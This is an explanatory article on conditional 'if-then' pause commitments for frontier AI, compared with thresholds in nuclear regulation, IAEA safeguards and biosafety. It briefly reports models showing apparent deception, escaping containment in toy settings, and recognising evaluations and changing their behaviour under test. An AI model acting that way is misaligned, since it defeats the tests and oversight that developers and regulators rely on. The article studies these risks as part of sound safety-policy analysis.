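# Conditional pause commitments in AI: capability tripwires, the power to halt, and commercial competition

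## What a conditional pause commitment is

A conditional pause commitment is a promise to stop specified work on an artificial intelligence (AI) system if the system reaches a stated level of danger before stated safeguards are in place, and not to resume until they are. So far most of these promises have been voluntary policies of AI companies, though a legislature could impose the same terms. Many writers call them "if-then commitments". The "if" is a tripwire, an observable condition that triggers the promised response, usually a test result showing a dangerous capability.

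What a pause stops depends on the stage a model has reached. In initial training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model performs well on a huge body of examples. Developers then refine the model in post-training to make it better at particular tasks or to make it refuse dangerous requests. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements. A commitment that covers only large initial training runs would therefore allow a good deal of progress to continue.

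Release, or deployment, means letting people outside the company use the model. The company can run the model on its own servers, where it can watch for harmful requests and block them, or publish the weights, after which anyone with some skill can remove the model's refusals. The company's own staff may use the model for months before release, and a promise about release alone does not cover that use.

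A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

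### Six parts

A complete commitment answers six questions.

1. **Threshold.** How much danger is too much?
2. **Test.** How will anyone find out that a model has got there?
3. **Decision-maker.** Who rules that it has, and can that person or body order the work to stop?
4. **Required halt.** Does training stop, or internal use, or release, or all of them?
5. **Restart condition.** What must the developer show, and to whom, before work resumes?
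6. **Penalty for breach.** What happens to a developer that carries on regardless?

A promise can leave several of these blank and still read well, so it helps to fill them in for a real proposal. Holden Karnofsky (2024) worked through the best-known example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He is not neutral, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is married to Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic himself in January 2025.

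His threshold is an AI model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The novice has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above roughly 10 percent. He is less exact about the weapon, which has to be "catastrophically damaging". His follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), gives figures for the damage. There he looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion, and only where the safeguards are hard to build, since a developer can simply install one that is quick and cheap. He ends up with six candidate tripwires: two about chemical and biological weapons, two about cyberattacks, one about mass persuasion and one about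 the automation of AI research.

The test is harder because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean giving novices a model, telling them to build and release a weapon, and comparing them with a control group. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, some closer to that experiment than others. In one of the closest, volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. In a less direct version, a human expert plays the AI over chat, so that researchers can see which steps beginners fail at and write quicker tests about those steps. The least direct substitutes are plain questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind of test when he was writing.

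A model that does badly on textbook questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a high score is only weak evidence that it would be one. Karnofsky therefore proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Once a model passes that, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, and he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has it. He also wants the developer to leave a margin by starting to respond when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

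The required halt is stricter than many summaries of the idea suggest. A developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may keep it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy "or even store" the model. In practice, he adds, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Development can restart once the same two requirements are met, and he proposes that a red team, a group paid to attack the safeguards, certify them only after trying and failing to break them.

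In Karnofsky's example, no one has the job of declaring the tripwire crossed, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. He reports that two companies' policies involve the board in key decisions and mention outside audits. He hopes for a profession of qualified auditors and for regulation, which he finds imaginable within two years or so. He also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, releasing a company when a rival that is not bound gets close to building more capable models. The follow-up paper sets enforcement aside. A year later, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found no agreement among experts on what companies should do once a model breaches a threshold.

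### Where the idea came from

METR worked out its original request to companies in early 2023 with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano, according to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk by METR's Chris Painter. METR asked developers which capabilities they would feel unprepared to handle safely today.

The case for a conditional pause developed in debate with people who were then calling for an immediate one. A later pause leaves safety researchers more powerful models to study. It might also last longer, since the will to stop should grow with the evidence of danger. A conditional commitment doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing, and far more people will accept "if a system would be very dangerous, don't build it" than a ban on the next model. But a conditional rule is harder to explain, has more parts for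 a company to game, and may trigger too late. Supporters thought a cautious trigger could make that last risk tiny. One version would stop a developer once its model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), in September 2023. One of its researchers argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer and that RSPs were the necessary first step. OpenAI followed in December with a draft framework under which it would not release a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored above "high".

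Governments took up the language at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, from Amazon and Meta to China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks saying when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Under the strongest clause, recorded in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they would in the extreme "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risk below the threshold. More organisations had signed by the UK government's February 2025 update. Of the six parts, the Seoul commitments included a halt and a duty to write down a threshold. Each company chose its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the text attached no penalty. Twenty-seven countries also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen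 work on severe AI risks* reported.

### Near neighbours

Several other policies look like conditional pauses, and the differences matter when somebody claims to have adopted one.

An unconditional moratorium stops work now, whatever the tests show. A moratorium with a condition for ending it is harder to distinguish from a conditional pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky imagined a US law banning training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day, with the implicit aim of keeping the ban until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. Such a law has a measurable limit and a restart condition. But it is still a moratorium because it has no tripwire and would apply from its first day even if every model passed every safety test.

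A speed limit, or pacing, slows the growth of capability without stopping it. Its supporters worry about the rate of change itself. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, for example, cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2032. *We're Not Ready* also describes a case that is hard to classify, a long sequence of small scale-ups with a pause after each, possibly going on for decades. This resembles a speed limit, and it counts as a series of conditional pauses only if each pause ends because there is evidence of safety rather than on a schedule.

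Disclosure duties require a developer to say what it is doing. California's SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind, and a California State Assembly analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach" next to SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor had vetoed. But SB 53 also requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the digest carried by CalMatters. Because the framework must be implemented as well as published, a company that includes a pause clause would seem to have a duty to follow it, though the bill does not require a pause from a company that leaves the clause out.

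A conditional pause commitment is hardest to distinguish from a promise to add safeguards with no promise to stop. Google DeepMind's first framework is a borderline case. Under it, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. Because of the second "or", the company could keep this commitment without halting anything.

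### Does the promise license a race to the brink?

People who think AI is already too dangerous object that a promise to pause once AI reaches a dangerous level of capability permits a company to keep developing it until then. Nobody can see clearly where that level is, and the company has commercial reasons to think it is further off.

The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should honour the pause commitment they would have made in 2020. A cautious person at that time might have said to pause if AI showed apparent deception or pretended to share its makers' goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some degree of agency, meaning the ability to pursue a task by its own actions. Models have since done all of these things or come close. The post therefore calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are warranted and companies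 have put them in place.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list was written after the events and its author could pick conditions already known to have been met. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" is also too vague to meet Karnofsky's demand for a plausible route to enormous damage. The item about deception is harder to dismiss, because a model that misrepresents itself also undermines the tests on which every other tripwire depends. The general suspicion that people move the threshold as they get used to each new capability can be fair even without the 2020 list.

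Karnofsky answers the broader complaint by first conceding, in *We're Not Ready*, that if it were up to him the world would pause now. But he feared that campaigning for an immediate stop would produce a partial one. It might cover only some countries, or ban big training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, which would lead to a burst of very fast progress when the ban ended. A conditional promise could win over people who think the danger is remote. He adds that agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause does not mean agreeing that they are the only ones, and that the list can be revised later. That last reply is logically sound, but as a prediction it relies on the assumption that revisions will tend to tighten the conditions.

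Karnofsky had changed his position by the time of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), in which he writes that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line". He cites Anthropic, which switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the range between those two findings a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. This is close to the critics' argument that a developer cannot see in advance where the danger begins. They conclude that a developer should stop on entering the zone, because a system in it is potentially dangerous, whereas Karnofsky concludes that a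 company stopping there alone would persuade hardly anyone and would mostly encourage its rivals.

### Two ways to fail

A commitment can fail because the tripwire does not fire when it should. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. The model may also behave differently under test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Pressure can also bias how people interpret the results. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the capabilities that would have forced a halt, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists the same incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy.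 A harsher halt makes biased interpretation more likely because the company has more to lose from an honest one.

The other failure is that the tripwire fires and the company doesn't stop. It may invoke an escape clause or rewrite the policy before it has to halt, and under a voluntary promise it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. One critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing at all if it can change the commitment at will. Karnofsky answers that revising Anthropic's policy took him about a year of effort, which makes such changes somewhat harder. He also says in the same post that he does not believe any frontier company will significantly pause or slow down on its own because of a policy like this.

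## How nuclear regimes set thresholds

Nuclear regulators have written tripwires into law since the 1960s, mostly using quantities that a gauge or scale can measure, such as pressure, temperature and kilograms of plutonium. AI developers have no measures this convenient. But even in nuclear regulation, the threshold for action is rarely the point at which harm begins, and inspectors' instruments are not precise enough for one of the best-known thresholds.

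### Reactor limits

Every US power reactor's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes a list of limits known as technical specifications. The company applying for the licence writes the first draft. Under a 1968 rule, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), it must derive the limits from its safety analysis, a study of how the plant would behave in a set of assumed accidents. The NRC can add other limits. A limit can be the same value the analysis assumes, such as a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in an NRC example.

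Reactor limits come in layers. The outermost is the safety limit, which protects a physical barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world. For coolant pressure, that barrier is the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a 2021 template for Westinghouse reactors, sets this limit at 2,735 psi, about 110 percent of the system's design pressure, though a plant can substitute its own figure. If a running reactor exceeds the limit, the operator has one hour to reduce the pressure and shut the reactor down, and needs the NRC's permission to restart. Some safety limits tighten as the fuel is used. The template's limit on the temperature at the centre of the fuel starts at 5,080°F and drops by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of heat that a tonne of uranium has produced.

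An automatic setting sits below the safety limit. When the pressure reaches this setting, equipment shuts the reactor down without a human decision. The rule requires the setting to be low enough for the shutdown to correct the problem before the pressure reaches the safety limit.

The lowest layer consists of limiting conditions for operation, which specify the least that the plant's equipment must be able to do for operation to be safe. They cover instruments that detect damage to the coolant system, the starting conditions assumed in the accident analysis, the equipment that the analysis relies on to stop an accident, and anything else that experience or a risk assessment has shown to matter. The NRC explained in a letter to operators that many of these conditions require every backup to be in working order, so that no single failure can disable a safety system. A broken backup pump poses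 no immediate danger, but the safety analysis assumed a working pump, so the plant is now outside the conditions in which it has been shown to be safe.

The response at this level is milder, and an operator usually gets a fixed time for repairs. If it misses the deadline and the specifications offer no other remedy, it must begin shutting down the reactor within one hour, finish within seven hours and have the reactor cold within 37 hours.

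Two of the template's conditions would be interesting to see in an AI company's safety framework. The first compares the core's measured reactivity, roughly its tendency to sustain a chain reaction, with the value that engineers predicted. If the two differ by more than 1 percent, the operator has seven days to re-examine the design and determine that the core is acceptable, and otherwise must shut down within six hours. A reactor can fail this condition even if it is running normally, because the gap shows that its operators understand it less well than they thought. Under the second condition, skipping a required test counts as failing it. The operator gets a grace period of 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, but only if it can reasonably expect the equipment to pass.

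### Where the margin comes from

A nuclear plant's safety analysis assumes that protective action starts when a variable reaches a value called the analytical limit. Gauges are not perfectly accurate, so an automatic shutdown set at exactly that limit would sometimes start too late. The setting therefore has to leave a margin for error before the limit.

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a method for calculating the allowance. Engineers list each source of random error in the chain of instruments and find a range wide enough to contain that error with 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence. They combine those ranges statistically and add any known bias in full. Where they lack the data for a statistical estimate, they must use a bounding figure and record the reason.

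The allowance for drift, the slow change in an instrument's error between calibrations, depends on whether errors in successive periods are assumed to be independent. Suppose a manufacturer promises drift of no more than 0.25 percent of the instrument's range in six months, and the plant recalibrates every 24 months. If drift always runs in the same direction, the allowance is four times 0.25, or 1 percent. If each six-month drift is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5 percent. Engineers argued for years about which assumption to use. The guide's general principle is to err towards a large estimate when calculating the margin and a small one when checking whether an instrument still works properly. An operator that knows little about its instruments therefore needs a larger margin and has to shut down earlier.

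The NRC acknowledges that inadequate allowances caused operating problems in the past and may have let plants run outside their permitted values. The industry has also disputed how large the margin must be. In comments on a 2014 draft of the guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, denied that a setting had to leave only a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding the analytical limit, and asked the NRC to endorse existing industry standards. The final version endorses an industry standard from 2018.

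### How a limit changes

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote in a 1974 guide that technical specifications "cannot be changed without prior Commission approval". An operator that wants a different limit applies for a licence amendment and supplies an analysis to justify the change. Limits do get looser this way. For example, the NRC published a model application for increasing the time a plant may run with one of its containment sprays out of order from 72 hours to seven days. These sprays help to control conditions inside the reactor building after an accident.

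An operator can also ask the NRC to approve a method for calculating the automatic settings. Once the method is approved, the operator can recalculate and change the settings without a new amendment each time.

A reactor operator proposes its own limits and often proposes changes to them, much as an AI company writes its own safety framework. But the operator needs the regulator's consent before a new limit takes effect, and a voluntary AI policy has no such requirement.

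### How much plutonium matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs. It has to decide how much missing material should count as a problem and how quickly inspectors must detect the loss.

The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly how much nuclear material a country must have before the chance that it could make a bomb "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost during manufacture. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on conversion time, an estimate of how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. This assumes the country has already built the necessary factories, practised with dummy material and finished the rest of the bomb.

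| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
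| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group of technical experts proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The quantities are still in use. The deadlines can be longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

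Critics have said for decades that the IAEA's significant quantities are too high. In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the agency to cut them by a factor of eight, and a later NRDC report called them outdated and technically erroneous. The group's estimates, which Cochran reproduces, range from 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb designed by an unsophisticated builder to 1 kg for a one-kiloton bomb designed by a very good one. These figures come from a campaigning organisation, but Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, half the international value, based on different assumptions about the adversary.

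Moore also gives his own explanation, not the agency's, of why the numbers have lasted. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would mean about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, and its member states would have to pay for them. In the agency's partial defence, it defines the significant quantity as an approximate planning figure, and people often misread it as the minimum for a bomb. Still, a country that wastes little material could build a weapon from less, and the inspection schedule does not allow for that.

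A single figure for highly enriched uranium also ignores how much the amount needed for an explosive chain reaction varies with enrichment. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, sustaining such a reaction inside a particular reflector takes about 400 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment and 28 kg at 90 percent.

Cochran criticizes the deadlines. He accepts the conversion time for metal, partly because he reckons that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he finds it puzzling that the detection goal is a month, since a country could have finished its bomb parts weeks earlier. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop the country, and that actual inspections are less frequent than the goals imply.

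### When the threshold is finer than the instrument

The most damaging criticism is that inspectors might be unable to detect the loss of a significant quantity at all. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in 1990, and Lyman (2005) revisited it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*. The hardest places to check are reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract plutonium from it. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is actually there. They record any shortfall as "material unaccounted for".

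Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements carry an error of 1 percent. The standard deviation is then 80 kg, so the plant will often seem to have lost or gained 80 kg even when no plutonium has been diverted. The agency's advisers wanted false alarms no more than 5 percent of the time, which means setting the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, an apparent loss of about 132 kg. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be caught 95 percent of the time, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Miller's figure for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant then at the planning stage, was 246 kg.

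If a thief took one significant quantity (8 kg) over the year, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were taken. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that loss with 95 percent probability would also go off in about 94 percent of years without theft.

The IAEA responded by adopting a looser goal, based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that this lowered the standard to suit the existing safeguards. The looser goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. Lyman thinks its removal could look like a tightening but could also hide how poor the accounting was. Since 2010 the agency has also not published how well it verifies weapon-usable material, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017).

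Inspectors who find a shortfall can declare a possible theft and probably be wrong, or look for an innocent explanation and miss the deadline. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokaimura, the unexplained total had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the system for measuring that powder had an uncertainty of about 15 percent. On 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, more than the 8 kg the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The agency had a threshold and a measurement that might have exceeded it, but still could not tell whether any plutonium was missing. It wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million and more than two years bringing it below 10 kg. AI developers have the same problem in the "grey zone" that Karnofsky describes, and they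 have no agreed figure equivalent to the 8 kg.

### What inspectors add

One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. In a week the example plant handles about 154 kg, so a 1 percent error is about 1.5 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to roughly 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. Miller reached the same conclusion for a sudden theft. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so "near-real-time accounting" relies on measuring material while it moves through the tanks and pipes, which is less accurate. A thief taking 150 grams a week would also stay well within any one week's error.

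Experience at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, casts doubt on near-real-time accounting. In 2001 the plant's operator described the system as fully operational. A pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and Lyman reports that nobody noticed until eight months after the leak began. The accountants were still the first to notice it, and several of the plant's safety instruments were faulty.

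Inspectors also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the plutonium balance. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the system at Rokkasho. Before the plant opened, inspectors checked its construction against the drawings, helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks, and recorded the pipework with a laser scanner so they could detect later changes. During commissioning, they found that sheaths inside one crucial measuring tank were trapping air and corrupting the readings, and had the operator cut them away at considerable expense. The site has a laboratory for testing samples, seals and cameras for detecting tampering, and instruments that track the level of liquid in the tanks. At an earlier German plant, inspectors tracked these levels by hand from the chart recorders of 25 tanks, and a cheating operator would have had to falsify many of the charts consistently.

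These measures would make a theft harder to hide, though how much harder is unclear. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant because it has too many pipes, valves and pumps. They consider such measures a supplement to accurate accounting. Lyman objects that the inspectors at Rokkasho share their laboratory with the operator. He also quotes the system's designers, who credited its success above all to "open and full cooperation" from everyone involved. Inspectors could hardly rely on such cooperation in a country trying to build a bomb.

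### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers based its limits on the time other governments would need to respond. Breakout time is how long a country would take to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. US officials put Iran's at two or three months before the deal, and the negotiators aimed for at least a year. One of the main caps limited Iran to about 5,060 working first-generation centrifuges for ten years. The others, which lasted 15 years, barred enrichment above 3.67 percent and limited the stockpile at that level to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium.

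A simplified calculation shows how the caps fit together. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and the formula is

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, estimated that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year could make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year, roughly enough for one bomb. The formula gives nearly the same answer for a country that starts with natural uranium, and much shorter times for one that starts with partly enriched uranium.

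| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time at 5,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | About 5,500 kg | About 4,800 units | Nearly 12 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | About 750 kg | About 1,300 units | About 3 months |
| Enriched to 20% | About 116 kg | About 390 units | About 4 weeks |

*The waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the first row and 0.7 percent in the other two.*

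Each cap makes sense only alongside the others. A limit on centrifuges would achieve little if Iran could stockpile 750 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, because three-quarters of the enrichment work would already be done. The permitted 200 kg is about a quarter of that amount. The ceiling on enrichment rules out the four-week route. If Iran used its whole permitted stock and enriched natural uranium to make up the rest, it would need about 3,900 units of work. Its first-generation centrifuges each did a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would take between ten months and a year, plus the time to reconnect them.

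Inspectors can check these caps by counting centrifuges and weighing cylinders, which avoids the statistical problems that arise at reprocessing plants. The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every plant. Miller estimated that a hidden plant doing 5,000 units a year would cover only about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. The year of warning also helps only if other governments use it to respond. Iran began openly exceeding the caps in 2019, after the United States had left the deal.

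## How biosafety sets thresholds and reviews them

Biosafety rules rely on lists of known agents and on committees that judge each project, because nobody has reduced the danger of a germ to a single quantity like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. The danger depends on how easily the germ spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what a laboratory plans to do with it. AI developers also lack a single measure of danger, so biosafety is probably a better guide for them than reactor safety.

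### From risk group to containment level

The main US rules for genetic engineering are the Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding, according to an NIH (2026) comparison of the current rules with a proposed replacement.

A scientist planning an experiment starts with the agent's risk group. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 and 4 agents can kill, but treatments or vaccines may exist for group 3 and usually don't for group 4.

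The next step is a risk assessment of the planned work, because the same agent is more dangerous in a procedure that sprays droplets than in a sealed tube. Genetic modification further complicates this assessment, since the risk group describes the natural agent and the modified one may behave differently. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which introduced the draft replacement for the Guidelines, asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point for modified agents.

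The assessment leads to a containment level. A federal handbook describes four, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each adds equipment and precautions to the one below, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). A BSL-1 laboratory is much like a school one, while in a BSL-4 laboratory people work in air-supplied suits or handle everything inside sealed cabinets. The level often has the same number as the risk group, but it doesn't have to. (Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on this scale.)

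Finally, the plan goes to the institution's own biosafety committee. SDBRI's *IBC Minutes* (2026) give an ordinary example from a California research institute. In February 2026, its committee considered a study that would expose rodents to dust-mite extract and a bacterial toxin. The minutes record the risk as "Low" and the assigned biosafety levels as BSL-2 and its animal equivalent. They also record "No" for two questions about whether the work belonged to a federal category of dangerous research. Members asked about the safety cabinet in the animal room and added inhalation to the possible routes of exposure.

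At present, a committee needs NIH's approval before lowering the containment level for any project, much as a reactor operator needs the NRC's consent to loosen a limit. The draft policy would let the committee decide alone for group 2 agents but still require NIH's approval for the first request to lower containment for a group 3 or 4 agent. It would also let one member approve some low-risk classes of work on the committee's behalf.

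The reporting rules add a safety margin at higher containment levels. Staff in a BSL-2 laboratory must report a spill or accident to NIH immediately if it clearly exposed someone, while those at BSL-3 and BSL-4 must do so if it may have exposed someone, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

### Who sits on the committee

The Guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. The others are typically the institution's scientists and safety staff, so the institution pays many of the people who judge its research. It also receives the grants that depend on their approval. At UNT Health, a Texas university, the committee's charter makes it an adviser to the vice president for research.

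This arrangement has an obvious weakness, but it is hard to say how often it leads to bad decisions. Members know the building, the equipment and the people, which an inspector from Washington would not. ABSA International (2026), a professional association for biosafety staff, told NIH that it supports "empowering and professionalizing" the committees. Since June 2025 NIH has posted the rosters of registered committees, and the committees must publish their minutes, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. Outsiders will be able to read what members asked, but probably not whether anyone pressured them.

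Federal reviewers are harder to assess. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publish the composition and expertise of the groups that review its riskiest proposals. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had not done so by December 2025.

### Two halts that scientists called themselves

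In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, while some experiments should still wait. NIH based the first version of its Guidelines on this approach.

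This halt had no tripwire, but it ended roughly as a conditional pause should, with the scientists agreeing on precautions for different degrees of suspected risk. That restart condition was weaker than proving the experiments safe, and much easier to meet.

The next halt began after scientists had already made the virus that caused concern. In 2011 they announced that they had created a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. About 60 percent of people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person, and critics feared an accident or misuse of the published results. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers on the virus then voluntarily stopped work and resumed in January 2013. On 21 February 2013, after the halt had ended, the US government published two documents setting out its new policies.

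The halt allowed time for debate. But the decision to resume research didn't depend on the new US rules, and the halt could do nothing about the virus that had prompted it.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain of function is a broad term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of this research raises little concern. In October 2014, after the H5N1 controversy and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for a small part of it. GAO describes this part as work "anticipated to enhance the transmissibility or pathogenicity" of influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects and contracts it thought the pause covered.

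The definition proved hard to apply to bat coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, through a 2014 grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. The researchers produced modified viruses that could infect human cells. Some critics say the pause should have covered this work. Others answer that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside both the pause and the review that later replaced it.

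Both sides were reading the same rule. To decide whether an experiment would "enhance" a virus, reviewers have to compare viruses, and checking only whether each one can infect a human cell will miss any difference in how well it does so. Whether enhancement is "anticipated" is a forecast, and the people best placed to make it are often those who want to do the experiment. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* says that the ad hoc group of NIH scientists who handled the Wuhan proposal in 2016 discussed concerns privately, then relied on assumptions without checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and its account is hostile, but the account is consistent with these weaknesses in the rule.

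The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. A department-level review would weigh the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely. HHS was the only agency to set up such a process. The work paused in 2014 could therefore resume once the government had a review procedure, whether or not scientists had settled their argument about the danger.

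According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the new panel saw only a handful of projects. Perhaps few were dangerous enough, or the panel may not have seen every project it should have, because HHS had not adopted standard terms by December 2025. GAO had recommended these terms so that HHS would identify proposals consistently.

The framework also focused on pathogens likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause significant illness and death. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but still did enormous damage, which showed the problem with requiring high lethality. In 2022, federal advisers proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

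### Policy from 2024 to late 2026

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It merged the rules for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and those for "dual use" research, whose results someone could turn into a weapon. More studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long campaigned for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but complained that the public would still learn little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist often on the other side of this debate, was also fairly positive, and said the policy's success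 would depend on how officials interpreted it.

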